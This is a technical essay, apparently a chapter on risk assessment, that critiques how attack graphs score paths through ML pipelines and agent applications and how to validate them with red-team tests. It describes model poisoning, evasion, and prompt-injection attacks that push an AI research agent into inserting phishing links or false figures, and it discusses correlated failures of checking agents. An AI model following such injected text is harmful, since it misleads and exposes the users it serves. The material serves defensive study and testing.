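Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw in a web server with likelihood 0.71. From there, either of two further steps leads to the goal, each with likelihood 0.5. Each path therefore has a likelihood of 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.355. If the program treats the two paths as independent, it gets:

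`0.355 + 0.355 − 0.355 × 0.355 = 0.584`

The paths aren't independent, because both fail if the attack on the web server fails. The correct calculation combines the two later steps before multiplying by the shared flaw:

`0.71 × (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.533`

The error grows with the number of paths. With ten such steps beyond the web server, the naive total is 0.99, but the correct figure is 0.71 because the attacker still fails at the web server 29 per cent of the time. The naive method therefore overestimates the risk to any goal that has many routes through one bottleneck.

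Bitton and colleagues' equations can lead to this mistake because each node holds a single number, with no record of which flaws contributed to it. In their own example, the two main paths share the attacker's query access to the model, but this access has a likelihood of 1, so counting it twice doesn't change the result.

An analyst can correct the error by calculating the graph twice, once with the shared flaw set to 1 and once with it set to 0, and weighting the results by 0.71 and 0.29. Each additional shared flaw doubles the number of calculations, so this becomes impractical beyond about twenty. Simulation scales better. In each run, a program decides at random whether each weakness works, gives the working ones to the Datalog engine as facts and checks whether the attacker reaches the goal. The share of runs in which the attacker succeeds is the estimated likelihood. With 10,000 runs,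 the estimate is usually within one percentage point of the exact result.

### Why cycles stall the calculation

Bitton and colleagues calculate a node's value only after calculating the values of all its parents, the nodes with arrows leading to it. The calculation never finishes if the graph contains a loop. In the version of the feature-store example with traffic in both directions, the attacker can reach the web server from the internet or from the store. To calculate the likelihood of reaching the web server, the program must first calculate the likelihood of controlling the store. That depends on controlling the web server, which depends on reaching it, so none of the three can be calculated first.

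One workaround is to start every derived fact at zero and repeat the calculation until the numbers stop changing, but the result can be wrong. Suppose an outsider can reach the web server with likelihood 0.5, exploit it with likelihood 0.71 to reach the store, and then exploit the store with likelihood 0.61 to get back to the web server. The correct likelihood of reaching the web server is 0.5, because anyone who arrives from the store has already been there. The repeated calculation settles at 0.64 because it counts the loop as another way in.

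The analyst can avoid this by first removing arrows that don't help the attacker, using the test that Ou and colleagues suggested for MulVAL's loops. Simulation also avoids the problem, because a Datalog engine adds only facts it can derive from those already established.

### A severity score from eight experts

The formula needs a score for each attack on a model, but in 2021 no scoring system like CVSS existed for these attacks. Bitton and colleagues built one from expert opinion using the analytic hierarchy process, which turns pairwise comparisons into weights.

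People usually compare two things more reliably than they rank a long list, but the number of pairs grows quickly as the list gets longer. The 24 attributes the researchers weighted would make 276 pairs. The method therefore sorts the attributes into groups and subgroups, and experts compare only items in the same group. The four main groups are the attacker's access and knowledge, the impact of the attack, the complexity that the pipeline's design adds, and the attack's performance.

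In one question, experts had to choose whether surrogate data or access to a sensor was harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much, on a nine-level scale. To see how such answers become weights, suppose an expert compares three things an attacker might want. The expert considers the model file 3 times as hard to obtain as the training data, the training data 3 times as hard as surrogate data, and the model file 5 times as hard as surrogate data. Each number in the table compares the item in the row with the item in the column:

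| | Model file | Training data | Surrogate data | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.64 |
| Training data | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Surrogate data | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three comparisons multiplied together. Dividing each mean by their total, 3.87, gives the weights.

These answers contradict each other slightly, because 3 × 3 = 9 but the expert answered 5. The consistency ratio measures such contradictions. For the model file, the analyst multiplies each comparison by the weight of its column, adds the results and divides by the model file's own weight:

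`(1 × 0.637 + 3 × 0.258 + 5 × 0.105) / 0.637 = 3.04`

Perfectly consistent answers would give 3, the number of items. The excess over 3, divided by one less than the number of items, is 0.019. Dividing this by 0.58, the average for random answers about three items, gives a consistency ratio of 0.03. The usual limit is 0.1, so these answers pass. If the expert had instead judged surrogate data 3 times as hard to obtain as the model file, the answers would be circular, all three weights would be equal, and the ratio would be 1.15.

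Eight experts in security and machine learning answered the questionnaire. The researchers asked any expert whose consistency ratio exceeded 0.1 to revise their answers, so all eight finished below the limit. Agreement between the experts was 0.75 on Kendall's coefficient of concordance, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. For eight people, this corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.71 between pairs. Bitton and colleagues count anything above 0.6 as strong agreement. Neither measure shows whether the answers are correct, because experts can be consistent and agree with one another but still misjudge how hard an attack is.

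The final score for each attack is a weighted average of its attributes:

| Attack | Severity score |
|---|---|
| Copying a model through queries | 8.0 |
| Evasion using only the model's decisions | 7.9 |
| Evasion using the model's gradients | 6.9 |
| Targeted poisoning through a substitute model | 6.3 |
| Targeted poisoning with full knowledge of the pipeline | 5.6 |

The highest-ranked attacks are black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's answers. They need little more than the ability to send queries and a general idea of the task. Poisoning scored lower, despite its potential harm, because it requires write access to the training data. The experts considered this access hard to obtain, and the attacker's access and knowledge make up about half of the total weight.

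This is a reasonable judgement about attacks in general, but it may not fit a particular company. If outsiders can reach the feature store but only internal programs can query the model, poisoning may be the easier attack. The attack graph already includes who can reach each component, so multiplying the severity score by the likelihood of gaining access would count the difficulty of access twice. Bitton and colleagues avoid this by using only the performance and impact ratings in their path calculation.

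### Recalculating the two pipeline paths

Bitton and colleagues base the likelihood for ordinary software flaws in the demonstration network on the CVSS version 2 access complexity rating: 0.71 for low complexity, 0.61 for medium and 0.35 for high. For attacks on models, they assign the same three values based on their own rating of the attack's performance.

The evasion path exploits one weakness. They rate the attack's performance as medium (0.61) and its impact as tampering (0.33):

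`0.61 × 0.33 = 0.20`

The poisoning path exploits the flaw in the web server (0.71), the injection flaw in the feature store (0.61) and the model's weakness to poisoning. They rate this attack's performance as low (0.35) and its impact as tampering plus denial of service (0.66):

`0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.10`

They conclude that the company should deal with the evasion path first. Poisoning has twice the impact in this calculation, but the attacker has to exploit two more flaws.

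The preprint's equation for attack performance contradicts this example, which uses 0.35 for low performance. The equation assigns 0.35 to high performance and 0.71 to low performance, so an attack that works well would be less likely to succeed than one that works badly. It looks like a copy of the equation for access complexity, where that order makes sense. With 0.71 for low performance, the poisoning path scores 0.203 and the evasion path 0.201, which reverses the ranking. The example's value is almost certainly the intended one, but it would be safer to check the equation in the journal version by Bitton and colleagues before programming the formula.

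The impact of 0.66 is a bigger problem. Both attack rules lead to the same derived fact, and the risk formula gives each node one impact, so the two paths should have the same impact. The researchers also list tampering as the only goal of this targeted poisoning attack. With an impact of 0.33, the poisoning path scores 0.05, or 0.10 with the equation as printed. The evasion path ranks first in both cases.

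The values 0.33 and 0.66 also imply that all kinds of harm are equally serious, since each counts for a third. The eight experts weighted them differently, giving disclosure of information 0.081, tampering 0.066 and denial of service 0.024.

CVSS's designers chose 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 as constants for a formula that produces a severity score from 0 to 10. Version 3 replaced them with two levels, weighted 0.77 and 0.44. Because these numbers aren't measured frequencies, a path likelihood of 0.15 doesn't mean that 15 attackers in 100 would succeed.

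The constants also hide large differences between models because they cover such a narrow range. An evasion attack that succeeds on 3 inputs in 100 would get 0.35 and one that succeeds on 90 would get 0.71, so a thirtyfold difference becomes a twofold one. Long paths score low too, since each additional flaw reduces the likelihood by at least 29 per cent. A path of five easy flaws scores 0.18, compared with 0.35 for a single hard flaw.

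### ATAG's scores for agents and paths

ATAG, the MulVAL extension for applications built from agents, calculates a score for each agent and each path. An agent's score is the number of its interactions with other agents multiplied by the attack success rate of its model's weaknesses. Gandhi and colleagues use the number of interactions as a rough measure of impact because an attacker who controls a well-connected agent can influence more of the application.

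This measure works poorly for their own mail responder. They count only links in the attack graph, which gives the orchestrator, fetcher, categoriser and drafter two each, so the count doesn't distinguish between them. Counting all the links in the application gives the categoriser four and the drafter three, although the drafter sends the stolen mail. Connections to outside services don't count. They also don't specify how to combine the success rates of an agent with several weaknesses.

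ATAG scores a path by multiplying the success rates and the scores of the earlier conclusions that each rule requires, as in the AND formula. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, it uses only the highest score. ATAG can also weight each rule, but the weights are all 1 in the following calculation.

In the mail responder, the small letters stand for the success rate of the weakness used at each step, and the capital letters for the scores of the conclusions:

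```
P = p              prompt injection
F = P × f          fetching of malicious mail
S = F × s          manipulation by pressure
M = F × m          wrong category
I = P × S × i      leak of instructions
D = P × M × I × d  leak of mailbox data
```

On a literal reading, substituting each line into the next gives:

`D = p⁴ × f² × s × m × i × d`

The score counts the initial prompt injection four times and the mail-fetching step twice, although the attacker has to succeed at each only once. If every success rate were 0.8, the published method would give 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11, while counting each step once would give 0.8⁶ = 0.26. ATAG would therefore rank this attack below an equally likely one whose six steps form a simple chain.

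The repetition extends across rules, because those for prompt injection, fetching and wrong category all use the same weakness of GPT-4o-mini. If their three rates come from one database record, that number enters the product seven times. Recording a true rate of 0.8 as 0.7 would then lower the final score by 61 per cent.

ATAG sorts attack paths by the score of their final conclusion. The four chains it lists for the leak of mailbox data all end at the same conclusion, so they get the same score and can't be ranked against each other. That score can't be calculated from the database alone, because the record for the leak of instructions has no success rate. Gandhi and colleagues report no calculated path scores for either of their applications, so their case studies don't test the ranking.

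### MATRA's rule compared with multiplication

MATRA, the method that starts from business harm, rates the likelihood of each attack route as low, moderate or high instead of using probabilities. An expert judges how much skill the route takes and how likely it is to get past the existing controls. Lookup tables combine these judgements with the attacker's capability to give the rating.

Van hamme and colleagues then apply a min-max rule. Each harmful scenario has several objectives, and each objective may have several routes. An objective gets the likelihood of its most likely route, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. The scenario gets the likelihood of its least likely objective, because the attacker must achieve all of them. The analyst scores likelihood and impact as 1, 2 or 3 and multiplies them to get a risk from 1 to 9.

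This rule explains why sandboxing didn't reduce the risk of a customer data leak through OpenClaw. The attacker must manipulate the model and get data out, and each objective has a highly likely route. The likelihood is therefore high (3), and the impact is also high (3), so the score is 9. The sandbox leaves open other highly likely ways to get data out, so the score stays at 9. The recommended limits on mail recipients and web addresses reduce the likelihood of getting data out to low (1), and the score falls to 3.

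The min-max rule and multiplication can rank paths differently even when the inputs are the same. The three weaknesses in the poisoning path have likelihoods of 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35. Multiplying them gives 0.15, while the min-max rule takes the lowest, 0.35. With the published impact of 0.66, the path's risk is 0.10 under multiplication and 0.23 under the min-max rule. The evasion path has only one weakness, so its risk is 0.20 under both, and the min-max rule therefore ranks poisoning first.

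Multiplying the likelihoods is correct if the steps are independent, and taking the lowest is correct if an attacker who can manage the hardest step can also manage the others. The steps are likely to be partly related, so the true likelihood is probably between 0.15 and 0.35. The chance that all steps succeed can never be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so this part of MATRA's rule gives a cautious estimate.

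Using only the likelihood of the easiest path can understate the risk. If an attacker has three independent paths to an objective, each with likelihood 0.5, the chance that at least one works is 0.875, but MATRA would use 0.5. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, and they recommend looking at all feasible paths as well as the easiest one.

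MATRA's rule has one clear advantage for agent applications. It takes the lowest likelihood among the steps, so repeating a step doesn't change the result. For the mail responder, the result would be the likelihood of the least likely of the six steps, however often the rules mention prompt injection.

Its coarse levels make some ratings unstable, though. Suppose an attacker of moderate capability faces a control that leaves only a low chance of success. If the expert rates the required skill as high, the tables give a low likelihood, and a high-impact scenario scores 3. Rating the skill as moderate instead raises the likelihood to moderate and doubles the score to 6.

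### Success rates and the number of attempts

For attacks on models and agents, the attack success rate is the most direct evidence of likelihood, but it applies only to the conditions of the test, including the model version. Gandhi and colleagues record a 64 per cent success rate for the poisoned-document attack on Llama 3. That figure doesn't show how often the attack would work on a newer model, or on the same model behind a filter.

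The number of attempts matters just as much. If an attack works 10 per cent of the time and the attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

`1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65`

A stranger can easily send ten messages to an agent that answers mail, so 65 per cent may describe the risk better than 10 per cent. However, the 65 per cent figure assumes that the attempts are independent, and they may not be. If a filter blocks every version of the attack for the same reason, ten messages are no more likely to succeed than one. If attempts tend to fail together, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds could be anywhere from 10 to 65 per cent.

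A path score should specify the period and number of attempts it covers. Otherwise, the analyst may multiply the chance of success in one attempt at one step by the chance of eventual success at another. The attacker may also be able to repeat only some of the steps. An attacker who keeps write access to the feature store can try to poison the model each time the pipeline retrains, but one who triggers an alarm on the first attempt may not get another.

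### What EPSS and AIVSS add

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security teams that also maintains CVSS, released version 4 of EPSS in March 2025. Unlike the CVSS constants, an EPSS score is meant to be a probability and changes as new evidence appears. But it doesn't estimate the chance that someone will attack one particular server, which also depends on how exposed and attractive that server is.

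EPSS doesn't score weaknesses without a CVE. In the demonstration network, it could score the Apache flaw, but probably not an injection flaw in the company's own feature store, and not the model's weaknesses to evasion and poisoning. Mixing EPSS with other scores would also distort the ranking. If the Apache flaw had an EPSS score of 0.05, using it in place of 0.71 would reduce the poisoning path's risk from 0.10 to 0.007. The evasion path would stay at 0.20 because its only weakness has no CVE, so the gap between the two paths would come mostly from using two different kinds of score.

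OWASP's scoring system for agents, AIVSS, does cover weaknesses without a CVE. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used version 0.5 to assess 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google standard that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The analyst gives each threat a CVSS score and then rates ten features of agents, such as autonomy, tool use, memory and interaction with other agents. Each feature counts 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present. The total, called AARS, goes into this formula:

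`AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) / 2 × ThM × MF`

`ThM` represents how far the threat has developed in practice, and `MF` how much of the risk remains after existing defences. Aviv and colleagues set them to 0.97 and 1, because they had demonstrated the attacks only in tests and assumed that there were no defences. One threat is that an attacker plants text that influences an agent before the user approves a payment. It has a CVSS score of 8.3 and an agent total of 6.5:

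`(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2`

This score is barely in the high band (7.0 to 8.9). If the rater lowered one of the ten features by half a point, the score would be 6.9 and the threat would become medium.

AIVSS can give the same weakness different scores in different designs. Reusing a signed payment authorisation scores 6.3 with a single shopping agent and 6.7 with several, because they can reuse it at the same time. An AIVSS score is therefore more specific to a deployment than a record that covers only the model version.

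However, adding agent features doesn't necessarily increase a score, because the formula takes an average. The planted-text threat falls from 8.3 on CVSS to 7.2 on AIVSS. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 and no agent features would get 4.9 on AIVSS, which is medium severity. AIVSS and CVSS scores therefore don't belong in the same ranking. AIVSS scores measure severity, so an analyst can't turn 7.2 into a likelihood of 0.72.

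The OWASP AIVSS project released version 0.8 of its scoring system on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP describes this version as a living framework and expects to update its list of risks. An organisation that tracks its scores over time should record which version it used and recalculate old scores when the version changes. Otherwise, it may mistake a new formula for a change in risk.

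### Testing whether a ranking holds

Since so many of the inputs are judgements, an analyst should check whether reasonable changes to them would alter the order of the paths. This takes four steps:

1. Give each input a plausible range instead of one value.
2. Change one input at a time and note where the order changes.
3. Change the inputs together and count how often each path comes first.
4. Repeat the calculation with another rule for combining steps, and with other assumptions about impact.

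The two pipeline paths show how this works. Each row in the table makes only the change described:

| Change | Evasion path | Poisoning path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.100 |
| Poisoning performance is medium instead of low | 0.201 | 0.174 |
| Poisoning performance is medium, and the injection flaw is easy to exploit | 0.201 | 0.203 |
| The attacker has an even chance of having surrogate data | 0.201 | 0.050 |
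| The lowest likelihood replaces the product | 0.201 | 0.231 |
| Both paths have an impact of 0.33 | 0.201 | 0.050 |

Changing a single likelihood rating by one level never puts poisoning first. The order reverses if the rating for the performance of the poisoning attack rises two levels, from low to high, or if that rating and the one for the injection flaw each rise one level. In both cases poisoning scores 0.203 against 0.201, so the paths are effectively tied.

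The two paths contain four weaknesses, each with three possible likelihoods, which gives 81 combinations. These aren't all equally plausible, so counting them doesn't give probabilities. Poisoning comes first in 16 combinations with the published impacts, but in only one with equal impacts. The company should therefore decide whether poisoning would really do twice as much harm before spending time on more precise likelihoods.

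If two paths often swap ranks, the analyst should report them as tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as the cost of a fix. When the order depends on the uncertain likelihood of one step, testing that step on the real system will help more than another round of expert ratings.

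## Testing whether the paths are real

An attacker may fail at a step that the rules allow, or succeed by a route that no rule describes. Tests can reveal both kinds of error, but NIST, the US standards agency, notes that red-team exercises take a lot of labour and time. Few organisations can test everything, so the graph is also useful for deciding what to test first.

### Turning a path into a test plan

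A tester usually starts with the highest-ranked path, or with an uncertain step that determines the ranking. To estimate what share of all paths is real, the tester should also test some at random, because the highest-ranked ones may not be typical.

Next, the tester checks each precondition. For the poisoning path in the demonstration network, harmless checks can settle most of them:

| Precondition | Check |
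|---|---|
| Outsiders can reach the web server | Connect to it from outside the network |
| The web server has the flaw | Compare the installed version with the published advisory |
| The web server can reach the feature store | Open a connection between them on the store's port |
| A caller can alter the training data | Change a marked dummy record in a copy of the store |
| The pipeline trains on the altered data | Look for the dummy record in the copy's next training set |

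The tester then runs the whole chain in an isolated copy of the system, with dummy data and no route to real users, because steps that work separately can fail in sequence. For example, a validation job may delete the altered record before training starts. In *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)*, Damodaran and Rowe (2025) divide preconditions into the success of earlier steps, the state of the system, and outside conditions such as the time of day. They recommend checking preconditions as late as possible, because a defender may have undone an earlier step.

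If a step in the chain fails, the tester can supply its result by hand and test the remaining steps. For example, if the injection flaw turns out to be harmless, an administrator can still place the dummy record in the copied store to find out whether the pipeline would train on it. That matters if someone later finds another way in.

Finally, the analyst corrects the graph. If the web server already has the patch, one of the graph's facts is wrong. If every fact is right and the step still fails, the rule may be missing a precondition, or the tester may lack the skill or time to make the attack work. If an attack succeeds but isn't in the graph, the analyst adds a new fact or rule.

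### False paths and missed paths

A false path is one that the graph contains but an attacker can't complete. A missed path is one that an attacker can complete but the graph omits. Two measures summarise these errors:

`precision = real paths in the graph / all paths in the graph`

`recall = real paths in the graph / all real paths`

(Work on AI red teaming also uses these terms for how well a classifier separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts, as in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), which is a different question.)

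Suppose a graph contains 20 paths and testers complete 12 of them. Precision is 12/20, or 60 per cent. A separate team that hasn't seen the graph then finds 10 working paths, of which 6 are in the graph and 4 are not. Together the two groups know of 16 real paths, so recall appears to be 12/16, or 75 per cent.

That figure is too high, because testers found most of the 16 by following the graph. The separate team's 10 paths are a fairer sample, and the graph contains only 6 of them, which gives a recall of 60 per cent. If the 12 confirmed paths are 60 per cent of the real ones, there are about 20 in total, and about four remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the team was equally likely to find every path. If obscure paths are missing from both the graph and the team's list, the true recall is lower.

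Missed paths are harder to measure than false ones. A tester can look for false paths by trying each path in the graph, but finding missed paths means searching the system without the graph's help, and an unsuccessful search doesn't show that there are none. Measuring precision involves a milder version of this problem, because a failed attempt doesn't prove that a path is impossible.

Precision also depends on whether it is measured over paths or steps. One wrong fact at a bottleneck can create thousands of false paths, so precision by path may be very low even when most steps are correct.

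### MulVAL against two red teams

In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared MulVAL's output with real attacks, in what they believed was the first such test of any attack-graph tool. The attacks took place over 48 hours in November 2012, on 199 virtual machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations. The machines ran ordinary office and server software, much of it badly out of date, and scripts imitated users who opened every attachment and clicked every link.

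The researchers scanned the machines with Nexpose, a commercial vulnerability scanner, and took the network layout from the configuration files. MulVAL produced 495,360 attack paths from this data. Two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces, then searched the networks for hidden keys. They used only public tools and known exploits, and logged 134 attempts to break in.

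The comparison counts machines, not paths, and asks whether an attacker could gain full control:

| | Attackers gained full control | Attackers did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph had a path to full control | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| The graph had no such path | 34 | 85 | 119 |
| Total | 40 | 159 | 199 |

Precision was 6/80, or 7.5 per cent, and recall was 6/40, or 15 per cent. The attackers took over 29 per cent of the machines that MulVAL had classed as safe and 8 per cent of those it classed as exposed. Since they took over 20 per cent of all the machines, a defender who picked machines at random would have done better than one who followed the graph.

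Sommestad and Sandström traced the 34 missed machines to two causes. Nexpose had overlooked the flaw that the attackers used on every one of them, and a single overlooked Windows flaw accounted for 24 of the 40 successful attacks. MulVAL's rules also assumed that a remote exploit gives an attacker only an ordinary user's rights, although these exploits gave full control. The researchers corrected each problem in turn:

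| Input to MulVAL | Compromised machines found, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Original scan and rules | 6 |
| Overlooked flaws added | 13 |
| Overlooked flaws added and attacker's rights corrected | 40 (39 in the paper's conclusion) |

MulVAL was right about the 13 machines in the middle row, but its paths to them included an extra step to gain full control that the attackers hadn't needed.

An attack graph can achieve high recall by flagging nearly every machine. When the researchers counted any level of access as a success, MulVAL found all 40 machines that the attackers compromised, but it also flagged the vast majority of those they didn't. Flagging all 199 machines would have given a precision of 20 per cent, the same as picking at random.

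The evidence about false paths is weaker than the evidence about missed ones. The teams had two days and rarely tried a reliable exploit from MulVAL's paths on the 74 machines, so a different team, or the same teams with more time, might have compromised some of them. This doubt doesn't apply to the 34 missed machines, because the attackers did take them over.

The test covered ordinary computers, with no models, pipelines or agents. Its results apply most directly to the beginning of a pipeline path, where Bitton and colleagues' extension relies on the same network rules and needs the same kind of scan. The error about user rights would matter more for stealing a model file that only an administrator can read than in the feature-store example, where an attacker with any account on the web server can connect to the store. Neither the test nor ATAG's case studies provide an estimate of accuracy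 for the machine-learning steps.

### Later comparisons

More recent work has mostly used easier tests. *From product recommendation to cyber-attack prediction* (2018) reports that five IT experts from partner organisations reviewed six predicted paths. They agreed that the paths were important, but this doesn't show that the attacks work. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* describes a Turing test of a related modelling tool. Judges in such a test try to tell a program's output from a person's, but an assessment that convinces them can still be wrong.

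Other researchers have compared their models with past incidents. *SoK* (2023), a review of research based on the ATT&CK catalogue, describes one model that its developers checked against the 2015 cyber attack in Ukraine and the 2016 theft from Cayman National Bank. Another model generated the sequence of steps in Triton, an attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant. Because these attacks really happened, they can expose paths that a model missed, but they can't show how many of its other paths are false. A developer who already knows how an attack unfolded may also write rules that fit it.

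*The MAL Simulator* (2026) presents a tool that simulates attacks and defences on a graph, but does not test the tool's predictive accuracy. The paper explains that a fair comparison with its real test network would need an attacker that follows the same strategy in both, and that the existing automated attacker is difficult to reproduce in the simulator. The developers did check one assumption, that false alarms are spread evenly across machines and attack steps, and found it was wrong.

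### Executable attack graphs

An executable attack graph links each step to a program that attempts it. *Automated Vulnerability Testing via Executable Attack Graphs* (Malzahn, Birnbaum and Wright-Hamor, 2020) describes a tool called AVRA that models a network, generates an attack graph from the model, then follows individual paths and launches exploits until it reaches a chosen goal. The paper reports a successful test in a virtual environment. The main benefit is repeatability, since two people who assess the same network by hand may reach different conclusions.

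Damodaran and Rowe developed the Effects Language at MITRE to replay documented attacks by known groups. A developer draws the graph, and the software runs it directly. It monitors preconditions while earlier steps are still running, passes results such as a downloaded file from one step to the next, and can abandon a step that hangs. These features matter for agents too, because a tool call may never return and a message sent in one step may take effect much later.

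AVRA's method tests only the paths already in the graph, so it can expose false paths but not missed ones. To find missed paths, a program has to explore on its own. *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) presents a tool, ADAPT, that does this and draws a graph of the exploits that worked. For one deliberately vulnerable machine, the graph merges the results of several runs. An analyst could look for paths that appear in ADAPT's graph but not in MulVAL's.

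Whether a path appears real can depend heavily on the program used to test it. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson ran four programs for a total of 1,700 hours in a cyber range, an isolated network built for security exercises. Lore compromised 97 per cent of the machines on average, Caldera 7 per cent and Infection Monkey none. An analyst who relied on Infection Monkey might have deleted every real path from the graph, so one failed automated test is a poor reason to mark a path as false.

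All of these programs attack ordinary networks. Their way of running and recording a chain should carry over to agents, but their exploits won't.

### Injecting attacks along a research agent's chain

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (November 2025), Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera measured how attacks travel through a working agent application. They studied AIRA, NVIDIA's open-source research assistant, which searches a user's documents and the web, summarises the sources, refines the summary with further searches and produces a final report, always in that order.

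If someone plants a malicious document and the final report is clean, the search may never have retrieved the document, or a later stage may have ignored it. To separate these cases, Ghosh and colleagues inserted direct attacks into the user's request and indirect attacks into the text that the search tools returned. Software then scored the output of each of the three summarising stages from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success).

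The tests used 22 scenarios, called threat snapshots. Each specifies where the attack enters, what it should achieve, where to measure it and how to score it. Eight were direct, such as a user asking for help with illegal drug production. The other 14 were indirect, such as retrieved text that tries to put a phishing link or false financial figures into the report. With 21 attacks per snapshot and five runs of each attack, AIRA ran 2,310 times and produced 6,930 scores.

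| Attack | Mean score at the first summary | Mean score in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Indirect | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The later stages removed more than half of the indirect risk and none of the direct risk. Ghosh and colleagues say that direct attacks grew stronger along the chain, but a rise of 0.02 is weak evidence for that. They also attribute a "68% and 65% reduction" in indirect risk to the last two stages. Those numbers fit only if they are the shares that remained (0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 = 0.17), which would make the actual reductions 32 and 35 per cent.

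The entry point may not explain the whole difference. The attacks in direct snapshots were mostly requests for harmful content, while those in indirect snapshots were attempts to insert material unrelated to the report. A stage that tidies a report might remove an irrelevant link regardless of its entry point, but keep harmful content that fits the user's topic. Testing the same attack goals through both entry points would better isolate the effect of the entry point.

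The averages also don't show that at least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 snapshots. When the researchers told the final stage not to include unrelated links or text, the average score on the relevant snapshots fell by about half, but each of those snapshots still had at least one complete success.

The scores cover only part of a full attack path. The indirect tests assume that the search has retrieved the malicious text, so an analyst still needs to know how likely that is. AIRA's tools could only search and read, so the tests leave out attacks that send mail or change a database.

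### Why step scores can't simply be multiplied

If an analyst treated the first and last stages as independent steps and multiplied their scores, the result for direct attacks would be 0.42 × 0.44 = 0.18, but the measured score at the end was 0.44. For indirect attacks, the result would be 0.38 × 0.17 = 0.06, but the measured score was 0.17.

The mistake is to multiply scores that already include the effect of the earlier stages. The correct formula for a chain of three steps uses conditional probabilities:

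`P(all succeed) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)`

The indirect figures roughly follow this pattern, because 0.68 and 0.65 are the shares of the risk that remained after each later stage. They aren't exact conditional probabilities, since the scores include half marks and an attack could fail at one stage but reappear at the next.

Testing the stages separately can still give the wrong score for a path. If half of all attack texts fool every stage and the other half fool none, each stage tested alone has a success rate of 0.5. Multiplying the rates for three stages gives 0.125, but the true rate for the whole path is 0.5. To score a path, an analyst should therefore measure the whole path, or measure each later stage using only attacks that got past the earlier ones.

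### How many trials a success rate needs

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so one trial shows only what happened once. With several independent trials, the tester can calculate a confidence interval, a range of success rates compatible with the result. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples:

`(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

Here `p` is the measured success rate, `n` the number of trials, and `z` is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. If an attack works in 3 trials out of 10, the interval runs from 11 to 60 per cent. More trials narrow it:

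| Successes | Trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 to 28% |
| 3 | 10 | 11 to 60% |
| 30 | 100 | 22 to 40% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 27 to 33% |

Ten failures in a row don't show that a path is false, because the attack might still succeed more than a quarter of the time. A tester would need 299 trials without a success to rule out a success rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. Small samples also make recall uncertain. In the worked example, the graph contained 6 of the separate team's 10 paths, so recall could be anywhere from 31 to 83 per cent.

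*HAVE* (Sammartino and Pasquini, 2026) corrects the estimated chance of success for individual steps in an attack graph of ordinary computers. Its program attempts a known exploit repeatedly, restoring the machine to a saved state before each attempt. It then blends the measured success rate with the earlier CVSS-based estimate, giving the measurement more weight when its Wilson interval is narrow.

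In simulations on a five-node graph, the method reduced the estimated chance of reaching the target by 38 per cent where CVSS had overstated the danger, and raised it by 132 per cent where CVSS had understated it. Memory protections can make a flaw rated 9.8 almost harmless, while a command-injection flaw rated 7.2 works regardless of them. The method improves the estimates for known steps, but it doesn't look for missing steps or try an attack along the whole chain.

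For an agent, the saved state has to include its memory, mailbox and documents, or one trial may affect the next. Restoring them still doesn't make all trials independent. In the AIRA study, each snapshot had 105 runs, but these were five repetitions of 21 attacks. If results for the same attack have a correlation of 0.5, the 105 runs contain about as much information as 35 independent ones:

`105 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 35`

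New attack texts would therefore be more informative than further repetitions of the old ones.

Scoring adds its own errors, and running more trials won't correct mistakes that a judge makes repeatedly. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge many outputs and compared its scores with people's on 99 final reports. Their scores matched exactly 76.8 per cent of the time and were within half a point 98 per cent of the time. The judge's average was 0.27, against 0.30 for people, so it slightly understated the risk. In a separate experiment on harmful content, three other judge models agreed only 66 per cent of the time.

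### Model updates and shared failures

Ghosh and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its tools or its code can make an assessment obsolete soon after it is finished. If an outside company hosts the model, the organisation can't save a copy of it and may not control when it changes. Testers can catch large changes by rerunning a fixed set of attacks after each update, but small changes are hard to detect. A fall from 30 successful attacks in 100 trials to 20 in 100 could be due to chance.

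Agents that share a model may also share its blind spots. Suppose a drafting agent follows injected instructions in 20 per cent of trials, and a checking agent fails to notice them in 20 per cent. If their failures are independent, both fail in 4 per cent of trials. With a correlation `r` between the failures and the same failure rate `p` for each agent, the formula is:

`P(both fail) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)`

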